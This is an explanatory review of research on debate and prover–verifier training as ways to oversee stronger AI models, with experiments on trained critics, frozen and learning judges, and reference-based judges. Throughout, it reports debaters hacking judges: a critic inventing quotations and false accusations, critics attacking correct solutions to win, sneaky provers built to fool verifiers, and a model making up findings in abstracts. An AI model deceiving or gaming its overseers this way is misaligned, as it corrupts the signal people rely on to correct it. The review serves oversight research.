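Two examples from the runs with a 100-word limit show a useful critique and a useless one. In the first, Alice had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. She calculated a lower limit of about 3.62 for one quantity and assumed that the quantity could equal it. Bob objected that at this value her equation has only one real root, while the problem needs three. The judge confirmed this and rejected the solution. In the second, Alice had correctly found the two values of x that make three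 logarithms a geometric sequence, and Bob accused her of contradicting herself. The judge worked through the algebra and sided with Alice.

Late in training, Bob mostly pointed out skipped steps or quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles sometimes won him a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority. Alice no longer used the hacks from the baseline, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed.

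It is hard to tell from a steady win rate in self-play whether the debaters are learning, because Alice and Bob may be improving at the same pace. The researchers therefore played versions of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Newer versions of Alice did better against a given Bob until about 40% of the way through training, and newer versions of Bob did better against a given Alice for about the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently. The two did not visibly cycle through the same strategies, and Alice's accuracy levelled off at about the same point.

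Debate reached its peak more slowly than the baseline. Only half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions, and the reduced learning rate slowed training further.

Training with this reward also overcame instructions to deceive. When the researchers told Alice to hide a mistake in every solution, she began with much lower accuracy, and in one case wrote that she was "supposed to give a wrong answer". During training, her accuracy rose to a peak similar to that of an Alice with ordinary instructions. This happened in both the baseline and debate, presumably because it was easier to win by solving the problem than by defending a deliberate error. This is a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

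### The critic can hack the judge as well

A critic trained against a frozen judge can exploit the judge's errors, just as Alice can. Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post that in early experiments without a word limit, Bob's critiques became much longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Alice's accuracy collapsed. If Bob wins whatever Alice writes, correct and incorrect solutions earn her the same reward, so training does not push her towards correct ones.

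The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. Bob lost reward in proportion to how far he exceeded the limit, but his private thinking could be any length. Accuracy was similar under all three limits. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive, used bold type for emphasis and occasionally dominated the game, but Alice's accuracy remained stable.

The wording of Bob's instructions made no lasting difference. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely by the end, and learned the same adversarial, nitpicking style under both prompts.

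Bob also benefits from moving second, because he can fit his critique to Alice's solution, while she has to write a solution that will withstand any critique. Kenton and colleagues see some value in this, because it tests Alice's solution more strictly. Still, they think judge hacking is the default result of debate training with current models and protocols unless something restricts the players.

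### A weaker judge and an extra rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues also tested debate with a weaker judge, to see whether it would rely more on the debaters' arguments. They switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems on its own. They then compared judging with no critic, with a critic, and with a critic followed by a rebuttal from Alice.

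The weakened judge was least stable without a critic and most stable when Alice could rebut the critique. With the rebuttal, Alice was nearly as accurate as she had been with the normal judge and a critic. The rebuttal had not helped the normal judge in earlier tests, presumably because the critique alone kept its verdicts reliable.

The arguments were poor. Facing the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, often in capital letters. Alice's rebuttals also used capital letters and accusations. But when Alice could rebut Bob, the judge focused more on the mathematics, and her opening solutions improved.

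An extra turn raised accuracy, but not because the debaters argued honestly. This makes the result harder to interpret, though it matters less than it would if people had to read the debates, because developers keep only the opening solution.

### A similar experiment in which the judge got worse

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment in which another team used nearly the same game and found that judge hacking increased. The debaters were copies of the open model Qwen3-30B, and the main judge was the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a standard set of competition problems.

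The team compared training without a critic, two forms of debate, and RLVR. One form of debate ended after the critique. In the other, the proposer replied to the critique and the critic then spoke again. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate produced proposers that were more accurate than those trained without a critic but less accurate than those trained with RLVR. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, all the methods gave similar results, probably because that judge was nearly perfect from the start.

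In the longer debates, however, the Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It sometimes agreed with the proposer in its first critique and then attacked the solution in its closing speech, when the proposer could no longer answer. The same happened with the stronger judge, but more slowly and less severely.

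A proposer can become more accurate while its judge becomes less accurate, because training depends on the difference in reward between correct and incorrect solutions. Suppose the judge first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of incorrect ones, and the critic's attacks reduce these rates to 20% and 5%. If 80% of the solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy falls from 84% to 35%. A correct solution still earns 0.15 more than an incorrect one on average, so training still favours correct solutions, though less strongly than when the difference was 0.5.

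The table sets the two experiments side by side.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Concurrent experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model | Qwen3-30B |
| Frozen judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or Qwen3-30B in a separate comparison |
| Problems | Unpublished competition-style set with room to improve | Harder levels of MATH, which the starting model could largely solve |
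| Length limits | Critiques of 50 to 150 words; private reasoning of any length | Up to 768 tokens each for private reasoning and for speeches |
| Last speaker | Critic, or Alice in the version with a rebuttal | Critic |
| Training without a critic | Accuracy peaked, then fell | Accuracy rose |
| Debate training | Accuracy rose and stayed near its peak; verdicts stayed reliable for longer | Accuracy rose; the judge rejected more correct solutions |
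| Debate runs | Four | One random seed |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to task difficulty. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and they think this is why the other team limited the model's private reasoning. A critic that sees mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find, so much of the reward it can still gain must come from misleading the judge. Kenton and colleagues also used more capable models and trained all of their weights.

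The word limits probably matter as well. When Kenton and colleagues left critiques unlimited, their critic took over the game much as the Qwen critic did. Speaking order cannot be the whole explanation, since the critic also spoke last in their main experiment. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

The evidence from the Qwen experiment is also weaker. It rests on one random seed and may favour debate, because the team spent more effort on the debate prompts than on those for training without a critic. But it shows that rising proposer accuracy does not establish that a judge is still reliable. On tasks without known answers, developers could not measure either the proposer's accuracy or the judge's reliability.

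### Does the critic have to learn?

If the critic is the adaptive part of debate, a critic that does not learn should eventually fail in the same way as a frozen judge, because Alice could look for solutions that fool both the critic and the judge. In early tests by Kenton and colleagues, frozen critics gave no improvement over the baseline, which supports this prediction. Results from Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, are evidence against it.

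Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N sampling in 2026 as a cheaper substitute for training. This method draws N answers from a model and keeps the highest-scoring one, without updating the model. The group generated 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater, this took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500 per question.

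The group could then calculate the result of stronger or weaker selection without generating new text. If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom in a pool of N, the chance that it is the best of n random draws is:

P = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

For example, the top solution out of 50 has a 2% chance of being selected with one draw and an 18% chance with ten. Reversing the formula gives the critiques that hurt a solution most. Proposer and critic strength can therefore vary independently, which is difficult to arrange in real training.

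The 28 questions covered programming, formal proofs in the language Lean, and visual grid puzzles. On the programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, so even this mild pressure led to judge hacking. Adding a critic eliminated judge hacking on the programming questions and reduced it on the Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal improved results further on programming and puzzles but made them worse on Lean.

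Selecting the strongest critique instead of a random one made almost no difference to accuracy. A critic with suitable instructions and no further optimisation provided nearly all the benefit. A follow-up comment suggests that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helps much more than searching for the most damaging one.

A stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming questions, mainly by finding numerical counterexamples. In one question, a random walk starts at the centre of a star-shaped network and continues until it has visited every point. The proposed formula gave an average of 6 steps for a star with two outer points. A weak critique also gave 6, and the judge gave the formula a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique gave the true average as 4, and the judge lowered that chance to zero.

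Yet the true average is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach an outer point and then four more on average to reach the other. The critique that convinced the judge was right that the formula was wrong, but its counterexample contained an error. The judge had to answer with a single word, without reasoning first, and evidently did not check the number.

Arcadia Alignment calls its result on critic optimisation inconclusive, because random variation could hide a small benefit. Unlike reinforcement learning, best-of-N can also choose only among answers the model already gives, and what works on one question does not carry over to the next. It would therefore miss strategies like Alice's impersonation of the judge, which spread to nearly every solution over thousands of different problems.

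Both sets of results may therefore be right. A fixed critic could be enough while the pressure on the proposer is weak, but fail once the proposer has learned what the critic fails to detect. Testing this would require training runs that differ only in whether the critic learns.

### When a judge can use a critic's help

A critic, whether or not it learns, helps only if it knows something the judge doesn't and the judge uses that knowledge. Elasky and colleagues tested this without training, on five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge. They scored verdicts with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and wrong answers.

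Debate improved macro-F1 over consultancy by between 7 and 16 percentage points for three pairs and had no measurable effect for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, while in the other two they were about equally good. In all five pairs, the debater could check answers better than it could produce them, so that ability alone was not enough for debate to help.

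The judges also differed in how they treated the critic. Elasky and colleagues examined transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict, to see whether it had worked through the problem itself. In debates, the judges in the successful pairs did so at least 91% of the time. One of the other judges, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it.

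Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the share of wrong answers that judges accepted, by 7 to 10 percentage points. The share of correct answers that they rejected hardly changed. Accepting fewer wrong answers is the more useful improvement for training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals changed few verdicts.

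These critics were free to agree, unlike Bob, whose reward depends on the judge rejecting the solution, so the mere fact that one objected was evidence that the answer was wrong. If a critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, an objection multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by eight. If training leads the critic to object to every answer, the presence of an objection is no longer evidence, and the judge has to assess its content. Results with untrained critics may therefore overstate how much a trained one would help.

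A further experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that the difficulty lies partly in persuading the judge. They trained Bob with the known answers while Alice stayed fixed. Bob learned to label Alice's solutions with reasonable accuracy when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the frozen judge to the right verdict. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its votes may have been too noisy to learn from.

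Bob's task is harder because the judge rules only on Alice's final answer, and a flawed argument can still end in the right number. Even after Bob points out a bad step, the judge might have to solve the whole problem to find out whether the answer is wrong. In the theoretical protocols, by contrast, a single false step is enough to decide the debate.

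## Training the verifier together with the prover

A judge that kept learning, as a GAN discriminator does, could stop rewarding a trick soon after it appeared. Each update needs a label, though. A GAN's labels come automatically, because each sample's source is already known, but labeling answers as true or false requires someone who knows which are true, and scalable oversight can't assume that such a person is available.

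### The label problem

Irving and colleagues kept the judge fixed in their experiment with handwritten digits because a judge needs labels to learn from the debates. If one player claims that a digit is a 5 and the other that it is an 8, the judge has to compare its verdict with the correct digit to learn from the game. A dataset of labelled digits can supply the correct answer, but supervisors who already knew the answer to a debated question would not need the debate.

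A judge can't correct itself by learning from its own verdicts. Suppose it gives a flawed proof a 75% chance of being right, and the program records "right" as the label. The loss is then −log 0.75, and training reduces it by making the judge more confident in its mistake. Human verdicts add new information, but also human errors. Any method that trains a judge therefore needs an anchor, a source of information outside the game that ties the judge's scores to the truth.

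### Who commits first

The most direct way to keep the verifier accurate is to train it on problems with known answers, as Anil and colleagues do in their prover–verifier game. Their guarantee that the verifier will be reliable also requires it to commit to its strategy before the prover does.

A small example from their proofs shows why. The right answer to each problem is 0 or 1, with equal odds. The prover knows the answer, the verifier doesn't, and the prover always wants the verifier to answer 1. The prover can send the true answer or send an uninformative 2 every time. It can't send 1 when the answer is 0, so a message of 1 proves that the answer is 1.

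The verifier can check for this proof, or ignore the messages and give both answers a 50% probability. In the table, a checking verifier gives answer 1 a probability of 99% after message 1, and 1% after any other message. (The original example uses 100% and 0%, which makes some losses infinite.) A player's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the verifier gives to that player's target answer.

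| | Verifier checks for the proof | Verifier ignores the messages |
|---|---|---|
| Prover sends the true answer | Prover 2.31, verifier 0.01 | Prover 0.69, verifier 0.69 |
| Prover always sends 2 | Prover 4.61, verifier 2.31 | Prover 0.69, verifier 0.69 |

If the prover commits first to sending the true answer, the verifier responds by checking, and the prover's loss is 2.31. If the prover commits to sending 2 every time, the verifier can only guess, and the prover's loss is 0.69. So a prover that goes first withholds all information. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people can't tell what is true.

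If the verifier commits first to checking, the prover does best by sending the proof whenever it has one, because sending 2 would raise its loss from 2.31 to 4.61. The verifier's loss is then 0.01, compared with 0.69 if it had committed to ignoring the messages, so it chooses to check.

When both players choose at the same time, the game has two Nash equilibria. In one, the prover sends the true answer and the verifier checks. In the other, the prover sends 2 and the verifier ignores it, and neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. A simultaneous game can therefore produce a reliable verifier but doesn't guarantee one.

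The verifier also has to commit to a strategy before it sees the problem. If it knew that the answer was 1, it could answer 1 without learning to check anything. Anil and colleagues compared eight arrangements of when the prover chooses its strategy, when the verifier chooses its own, and when the problem arrives. Only the two in which the verifier chooses first guarantee a reliable protocol.

The order is reversed in the GAN formula, min_G max_D V, where the generator commits first and the discriminator responds as well as it can. At the optimum the discriminator can only guess, and its loss per example is log 2 (about 0.69), the same as the judge's in flood-the-zone. In a GAN this means training has succeeded, because the generator can reduce the best possible discriminator to guessing only by matching the data.

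Even an ideal GAN would fail if the order were reversed and the discriminator had to commit first. In the example where 80% of human answers state a common error, the discriminator's best choice would be to output 1/2 for both answers, which guarantees a V of −1.39. If it committed to the earlier outputs of 0.615 and 0.286, the generator could push V down to −1.59. But a discriminator that always outputs 1/2 gives the generator no reason to move towards the data. In theory, then, the generator needs to commit first in a GAN, while the verifier needs to commit first in a prover–verifier game.

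Neither player truly leads in the alternating updates that Anil and colleagues used in practice. For a version of the small example, they proved that gradient descent reaches the reliable protocol if the verifier learns much faster than the prover. If the prover leads, meaning that its updates also account for how the verifier will respond, those updates point in the opposite direction and training ends in uninformative messages.

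A verifier can reach high accuracy during training without learning to check proofs, by relying on a habit in the prover's messages that happens to go with the right answer. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze each trained verifier and attacked it, first by training the prover further and then by optimising the messages directly. In the small example, the verifier's precision (the share of its "yes" answers that were right) stayed at 100%, while the precision of a verifier trained with a prover that always helped was zero under the same attacks. In the task with coloured plus signs, precision was 100% against the retrained prover and 99% against the optimised messages, although these are the best results from four random seeds.

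### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues applied the verifier-first game to language models in 2024. In each round, they retrained the verifier on helpful and sneaky solutions, then trained the prover against it. All the models came from the GPT-4 family. The researchers added 100,000 validated problems from ChatGPT to an existing set.

The verifier's loss on a pair of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect, was −log σ(s), where σ is the sigmoid function and s is the correct solution's score minus the incorrect one's. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when the correct solution scores 2 points higher.

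To compute the prover's reward, the training program shifted the verifier's scores so that each batch averaged zero. A solution with an above-average score received its shifted score as the reward if it fitted the prover's role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and the negative of that score if it didn't. All other solutions received −1.

This reward gives more weight to being convincing than to being correct. A helpful prover loses only 0.1 points for a wrong solution that scores 0.1 above average, but loses 1 point for a correct solution that scores 0.1 below average.

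Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward closer to their theory, which gave a flat penalty to every solution that didn't fit the prover's role and the verifier's score to every solution that did. It worked less well. They suspected that the helpful and sneaky provers soon developed different styles. Since most helpful solutions were correct and most sneaky ones were wrong, the verifier could score well by recognising the style. It would then be learning which prover wrote a solution, much as a GAN discriminator learns where a sample came from, even though it was trained on labels for correctness.

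A test with a very small classifier supported this explanation. Under the theoretical reward, the classifier could easily tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones throughout training. Under the reward that worked better, it could tell them apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but hardly better than chance in the last round.

Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifiers by training separate sneaky provers to fool them, using three different rewards. These attacks generally took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier was pretrained with a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 steps. With a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept working until round 4.

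Training became unstable when the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

The researchers also tested whether solutions written for a small verifier are easier for people to check. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected almost 16,000 judgements. The contractors judged solutions from later rounds of the helpful prover faster and more accurately. By the last round, its solutions were as easy to check as those of the untrained prover, and more of them were correct.

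An earlier pilot suggested that people also became worse at recognising sneaky solutions as training went on. It involved only ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Kirchner and colleagues called the pilot potentially flawed.

Training for legibility limited the prover's gain in accuracy. The helpful prover was more accurate than the untrained model but less accurate than a prover trained only to get the right answer. However, the prover trained only for correctness came to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. The contractors were slower and less accurate at judging them.

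Kirchner and colleagues could only hope that a prover trained on solved problems would also write checkable solutions to questions without known answers. They didn't test this, and their one dataset contained fairly easy problems with standard solutions.

### Longer exchanges and worst cases

Hammond and Adam-Day criticised the game because the verifier receives one message and can't ask questions, which limits the game to problems in NP, where a single message can prove the answer. They also constructed a problem for which a valid protocol need not be a verifier-first equilibrium, or vice versa. This problem falls outside the assumptions of Anil and colleagues' guarantee.

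A neural interactive proof instead lets the verifier and prover exchange several messages. In theory, this extends the game to problems in PSPACE, the same complexity class that debate reaches. A version with two provers that can't communicate with each other reaches the larger class NEXP, because the verifier can question them separately and compare their answers.

Hammond and Adam-Day also had the verifier minimise its worst-case loss, whereas Anil and colleagues used its average loss. The average can be tiny even if the verifier always gets some problems wrong. If a verifier is always wrong on one problem in 1,000 and right on the rest, its average error rate is 0.1% but its worst-case error rate is 100%. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that, with the worst-case loss, the approximate verifier-first equilibria of their game are exactly the valid proof systems. But calculating this loss requires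 the right answer to every problem, including the hardest.

They compared the protocols on a programming task, with GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. For each problem, they took two human-written solutions and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one, typically by changing about seven characters. The verifier had to decide whether a program was correct. They fine-tuned both models over eight rounds on conversations in which the verifier had decided correctly.

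Every protocol, including debate with a trained judge, improved accuracy modestly over a verifier trained alone. The two new protocols improved it most, by about 11%. The version with two provers also had the smallest share of programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts.

The verifier trained alone and the debate judge both accepted too few programs at first. Training made this worse because it kept only the conversations with correct verdicts, so a judge that mostly rejected programs was then trained mostly on rejections. Hammond and Adam-Day fixed this by replacing some of the verifier's decisions with the true labels. The verifier trained alone then became much more accurate, so part of the original advantage of interacting with a prover may have come from a weak baseline. Under every protocol, the change also reduced the share of programs that the verifier always got wrong,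 with particularly good results for debate.

### Judges that learn in advance or need regular updates

A judge can also learn from known answers first and then stay frozen, as in the experiment with handwritten digits. Two experiments with language models trained the judge this way on questions about long texts. Kirchner and colleagues describe a 2023 progress update from Anthropic in which Radhakrishnan reported that supervised training made debaters more convincing and judges more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters to win. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, this made the judge's verdicts more accurate in debate but not in consultancy, where no opponent replies. A judge trained in advance is still open to judge hacking.

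Updating a reward model during training addresses this weakness but brings back the need for labels. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026) discusses three such methods, PRIME, TANGO and AIRL-S. Each trains two models together, one that writes reasoning steps and one that scores each step, and each requires labels that mark whether the final answers are correct.

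Kirchner and colleagues also needed known answers when they rewarded a prover only for the verifier's score. They ended each round once fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct, then added equal numbers of its correct and incorrect solutions to the verifier's training data. Larger verifiers needed fewer rounds to become hard to exploit. But in the flawed pilot, people were not significantly better at judging solutions from later rounds.

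### Learning from reference answers

Some recent methods, like GANs, train a judge to tell a model's output from reference examples. These methods need good examples, but don't necessarily need anyone to check the model's own answers.

The Generative Adversarial Reasoner of Liu and colleagues uses the most external signals to train its discriminator. The discriminator first learns from a commercial AI model's verdicts on whether individual slices of reasoning are sound, then from reference reasoning and known final answers. Training on final answers assumes that correct answers usually follow from sound reasoning, so a bad step counts as sound if the solution happens to reach the correct answer.

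RARO, the method Cai and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs only expert answers. A single model acts as both writer and critic, and the critic compares an expert answer with a generated one. The critic can return a tie, so it doesn't have to pick one when the two look equally good. Bou and colleagues note that RARO's reported accuracy was lower than RLVR's.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of expert behaviour. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) applied it to reasoning in a method called R-AIRL. Its judge learns from experts' written reasoning and from deliberately corrupted copies of that reasoning. Expert reasoning is harder to collect than answers, and the corrupted copies may not resemble the mistakes a model actually makes.

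Bou and colleagues' own method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), published in October 2026, uses only final answers as references. A language model reasons about a question and gives an answer. A separate judge sees the question and answer but not the reasoning, and estimates the probability that the answer came from the reference set. The model's reward is this probability, or zero if the response is badly formatted. The judge learns from reference answers and the model's latest answers, as a GAN discriminator does.

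| Method | What the judge learns from | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Generative Adversarial Reasoner | Slices of reference and generated reasoning | Known final answers, reference reasoning and another model's verdicts |
| RARO | Pairs of expert and generated answers | Expert answers |
| R-AIRL | Expert reasoning and corrupted copies | Expert reasoning |
| RAL | Single reference and generated answers | Reference answers |

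Bou and colleagues first tested RAL on three tasks whose answers a program could check, but they used the program only for evaluation. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers, writing an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number (Countdown-Code), and working out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure. The table gives the share of problems solved, with judge sizes in billions of parameters (B).

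| Task | RLVR | RAL, smaller judge | RAL, larger judge | Fine-tuning on the references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 93.8% | 86.1% (0.6B) | 94.9% (4B) | 0.5% |
| Countdown-Code | 85.8% | 71.8% (1.7B) | 87.8% (32B) | 44.9% |
| Molecular formulas | 67.9% | 77.3% (8B) | 81.6% (32B) | 94.5% |

With a large enough judge, RAL roughly matched RLVR on the first two tasks and did better on the third. One possible reason is that a judge can score some wrong answers above others, whereas a checker gives them all the same reward, so the model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. However, fine-tuning the model to reproduce the references worked better than either method on molecular formulas. RAL also trained for longer than the RLVR baseline.

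These tasks suit the method unusually well because each question has only one correct answer. The product of 1,234 and 5,678 is 7,006,652, so any answer that differs from the reference is wrong, and a label showing where an answer came from is evidence of whether it is correct. When a question has several correct answers, the judge may learn to reject a correct one because it doesn't resemble the references.

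The multiplication task also shows how to interpret a discriminator's accuracy. Suppose the model answers a share a of the problems correctly, and the judge recognises every wrong product. It then identifies all the references and all the model's wrong answers, but mistakes the model's correct answers for references. With equal numbers of reference and generated answers, its accuracy is:

½ + ½(1 − a) = 1 − a/2

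This judge is right 100% of the time when the model always fails, 70% when the model solves 60% of the problems, and 50% when it solves them all. A judge that can't multiply might check only that the answer has seven digits and ends in 2, so it couldn't tell 7,106,652 from the right answer. A model that learned to pass these two checks would keep that judge at 50% while getting nearly every problem wrong. So judge accuracy near 50% indicates progress only if the model's accuracy on the task also rises.

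In the multiplication experiment, the judge's accuracy approached 50% as the model solved more problems. In Countdown-Code, the judge's accuracy stayed above 50% even though the model improved, perhaps because most targets can be reached in several ways and the model's solutions looked different from the references. Bou and colleagues could interpret these results because they had kept a program that checked the answers. Developers without any correct answers could not tell whether the model had learned the task or the judge had stopped detecting mistakes.

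RAL also gave consistently better results with larger judges, and on some tasks the judge had to be much larger than the model it trained. Oversight has to cope with the opposite case, in which the judge is less capable than the model. Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers could be far smaller than the prover, probably because they had correctness labels to learn from and a full written solution to check.

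Bou and colleagues also applied RAL to writing scientific abstracts, which no program can check. In one test, the references were biomedical abstracts, but the prompt didn't mention the subject. A model trained with RAL learned to write varied biomedical abstracts. For comparison, they trained a model against a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was told that the real abstracts were biomedical and had to pick the real one from a pair. This model's reward kept rising, but 125 of its last 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. The two judges differed in other ways too, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of updating the judge.

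In the other test, the model wrote abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only the titles. Scientists compared each one with the real abstract and tried to pick out the generated one. They chose wrongly 55% of the time after RAL training, compared with 44% before it and 21% to 37% for three leading commercial models. As training went on, the abstracts presented more coherent arguments, with hypotheses based on preliminary findings that the model had made up.

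## Access to the opponent through gradients or through arguments

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the model is trained only on the judge's score for its answer. A GAN generator is also trained on the discriminator's gradient, which shows how small changes to its sample would alter the score. Debaters normally have no gradient access to the judge or to each other, but they can read what the opponent has said and reply before the judge decides.

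### One score or a thousand derivatives

To update the generator, the training program starts with a sample x = G(z). With θ for the generator's weights, the chain rule gives the gradient of its loss:

∇_θ log(1 − D(G(z))) = −J(z)ᵀ ∇ₓD(x) / (1 − D(x))

∇ₓD(x) gives the rate at which the discriminator's output changes as each individual pixel gets brighter. J(z) gives the rate at which each pixel changes with each of the generator's weights. Together they determine how to change the weights so that the sample scores higher. For an image of 1,000 pixels, ∇ₓD(x) contains 1,000 numbers, one for each pixel.

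Suppose an image has only two pixels, and the discriminator applies a sigmoid to the raw score 2x₁ − x₂. If D(x) is 0.2, the derivatives of the generator's loss, log(1 − D), are −0.4 for the first pixel and 0.2 for the second. The generator can therefore lower its loss by brightening the first pixel and darkening the second, which it could not work out from the score of 0.2 alone.

A debater learns through a policy gradient, which in its standard form is:

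θ ← θ + α(r − b) ∇_θ log π_θ(y | q)

θ stands for the debater's weights, and π_θ(y | q) is the probability that the debater writes statement y after reading q. The reward is r, the average reward for comparable attempts is b, and the step size is α. The gradient comes from the debater's own network, and the judge contributes only r.

If a statement scores 0.75 and the average is 0.5, the update makes the whole statement more likely, including any mistakes the judge overlooked. Training can separate the useful parts from the rest only by comparing many debates. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the average of eight votes had nine possible values, so each verdict carried at most about 3.2 bits of information, leaving aside penalties for length and format.

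Kenton and colleagues made the scores easier to compare by keeping the earlier turns of a debate fixed and sampling several versions of the next turn. If two critiques of the same solution earn Bob scores of 0.5 and 0.125, the difference cannot come from the solution.

A program with access only to a discriminator's scores could still estimate their derivatives by changing one pixel at a time. For an image of 1,000 pixels, this would take 1,001 scorings, whereas backpropagation computes all the derivatives in one backward pass. With access to gradients, learning how a discriminator responds therefore takes much less computation.

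### A perfect discriminator gives no direction

A discriminator's gradients can vanish when it becomes very accurate. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) traced this problem to the shape of the data. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into images of 1,000 pixels can produce only images on a thin surface within the space of all possible images. Real images also seem to lie close to a thin surface. Two such surfaces almost never overlap by more than a negligible amount, so some discriminator can separate real from generated images perfectly.

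Suppose every image is a single pixel, with brightness 0.50 if real and 0.49 if generated. A perfect discriminator could output 0 for any brightness up to 0.493 and 1 from 0.497 upwards. Its derivative at 0.49 is then zero, even though a slightly brighter pixel would pass as real.

Arjovsky and Bottou proved that the problem appears before the discriminator is quite perfect. If its outputs and slopes are within ε of those of a perfect discriminator, the gradient of the original generator loss is smaller than:

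M · ε / (1 − ε)

M measures how much the generator's samples change when its weights change. If M is 10, the limit is about 0.1 for ε = 0.01 and about 0.001 for ε = 0.0001.

They also tested this on a DCGAN, a standard GAN for images, after 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data. Each time, they froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator sometimes reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 updates, even when the samples looked good. After 4,000 discriminator updates, the generator's gradient had shrunk by about five orders of magnitude in what they called the best case.

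Goodfellow and colleagues suggested a substitute loss, −log D(G(z)), which keeps the gradient from vanishing but can make it unreliable. Its gradient contains the discriminator's slope divided by its output. When the discriminator is nearly perfect, both are almost zero on generated samples, so small errors determine the ratio. An error of 0.001 in the slope changes the ratio by 1 if the output is 0.001, but by 100 if the output is 0.00001.

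Under a simplified model of these errors, Arjovsky and Bottou showed that the updates have infinite variance and no preferred direction. They considered the model's assumption of independent errors too strong, so they also measured the gradients in the DCGAN. The gradients grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, except when the GAN had already converged. Updating the generator with these gradients made its samples worse.

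One remedy is to add random noise to both real and generated images. In the one-pixel example, noise would make the two ranges of brightness overlap. The discriminator's output would then rise gradually from one range to the other, which would again give the generator a usable gradient.

### A judge who is always right

A perfect judge gives every correct answer 1 and every wrong answer 0, so its verdicts are as flat as those of a perfect discriminator. A debater can still learn from them, because a policy gradient doesn't use the judge's slope and only requires some of the debater's attempts to score higher than others.

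Suppose training compares eight attempts at each question. If the debater is right 60% of the time, all eight get the same reward on only 1.7% of questions. If it is right 1% of the time, this happens on 92% of questions, nearly always because every attempt is wrong. Even a perfect judge therefore gives too little signal when the questions are much too hard for the debater. Easier questions could help, as could partial credit from a judge who can tell a nearly correct answer from a wild guess.

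A perfect discriminator would cause a worse problem, even for a model trained with a policy gradient. It would identify where each answer came from and give 0 to everything the model writes, including correct answers, so all eight attempts would earn the same reward on every question. A judge of truth, such as the answer checker used in RLVR, rewards a correct answer regardless of its source. Training with that checker produced the most accurate model in Kenton and colleagues' experiments.

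The critic, Bob, is the player who would lose the training signal if the judge were right regardless of the critique. Bob would earn 0 against a correct solution and 1 against a wrong one, and no critique could change either result. This would do little harm, since such a judge doesn't need a critic. Bob can learn something useful when the judge needs a good critique to be right.

### Replying before the verdict

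A discriminator cannot adapt to a new kind of deceptive sample until its next update. By then, the generator has already been rewarded for the sample that fooled the discriminator. A debater can respond to a misleading argument within the same exchange, before either side is rewarded, and can show the judge exactly where the argument is flawed.

Irving and colleagues designed a game played by people to test this. Two debaters, but not the judge, see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each debater may reveal one pixel to the judge. One debater, Alice, truthfully says it shows a cat and draws a small rectangle around what she says is its green eye. The other, Bob, claims it shows a dog playing in grass and the green patch is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a pixel for which Bob has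 no plausible explanation, and Alice reveals it.

Irving and colleagues played this game informally on a website and found that lying was extremely difficult when the players knew how to play. They left a formal test for later work.

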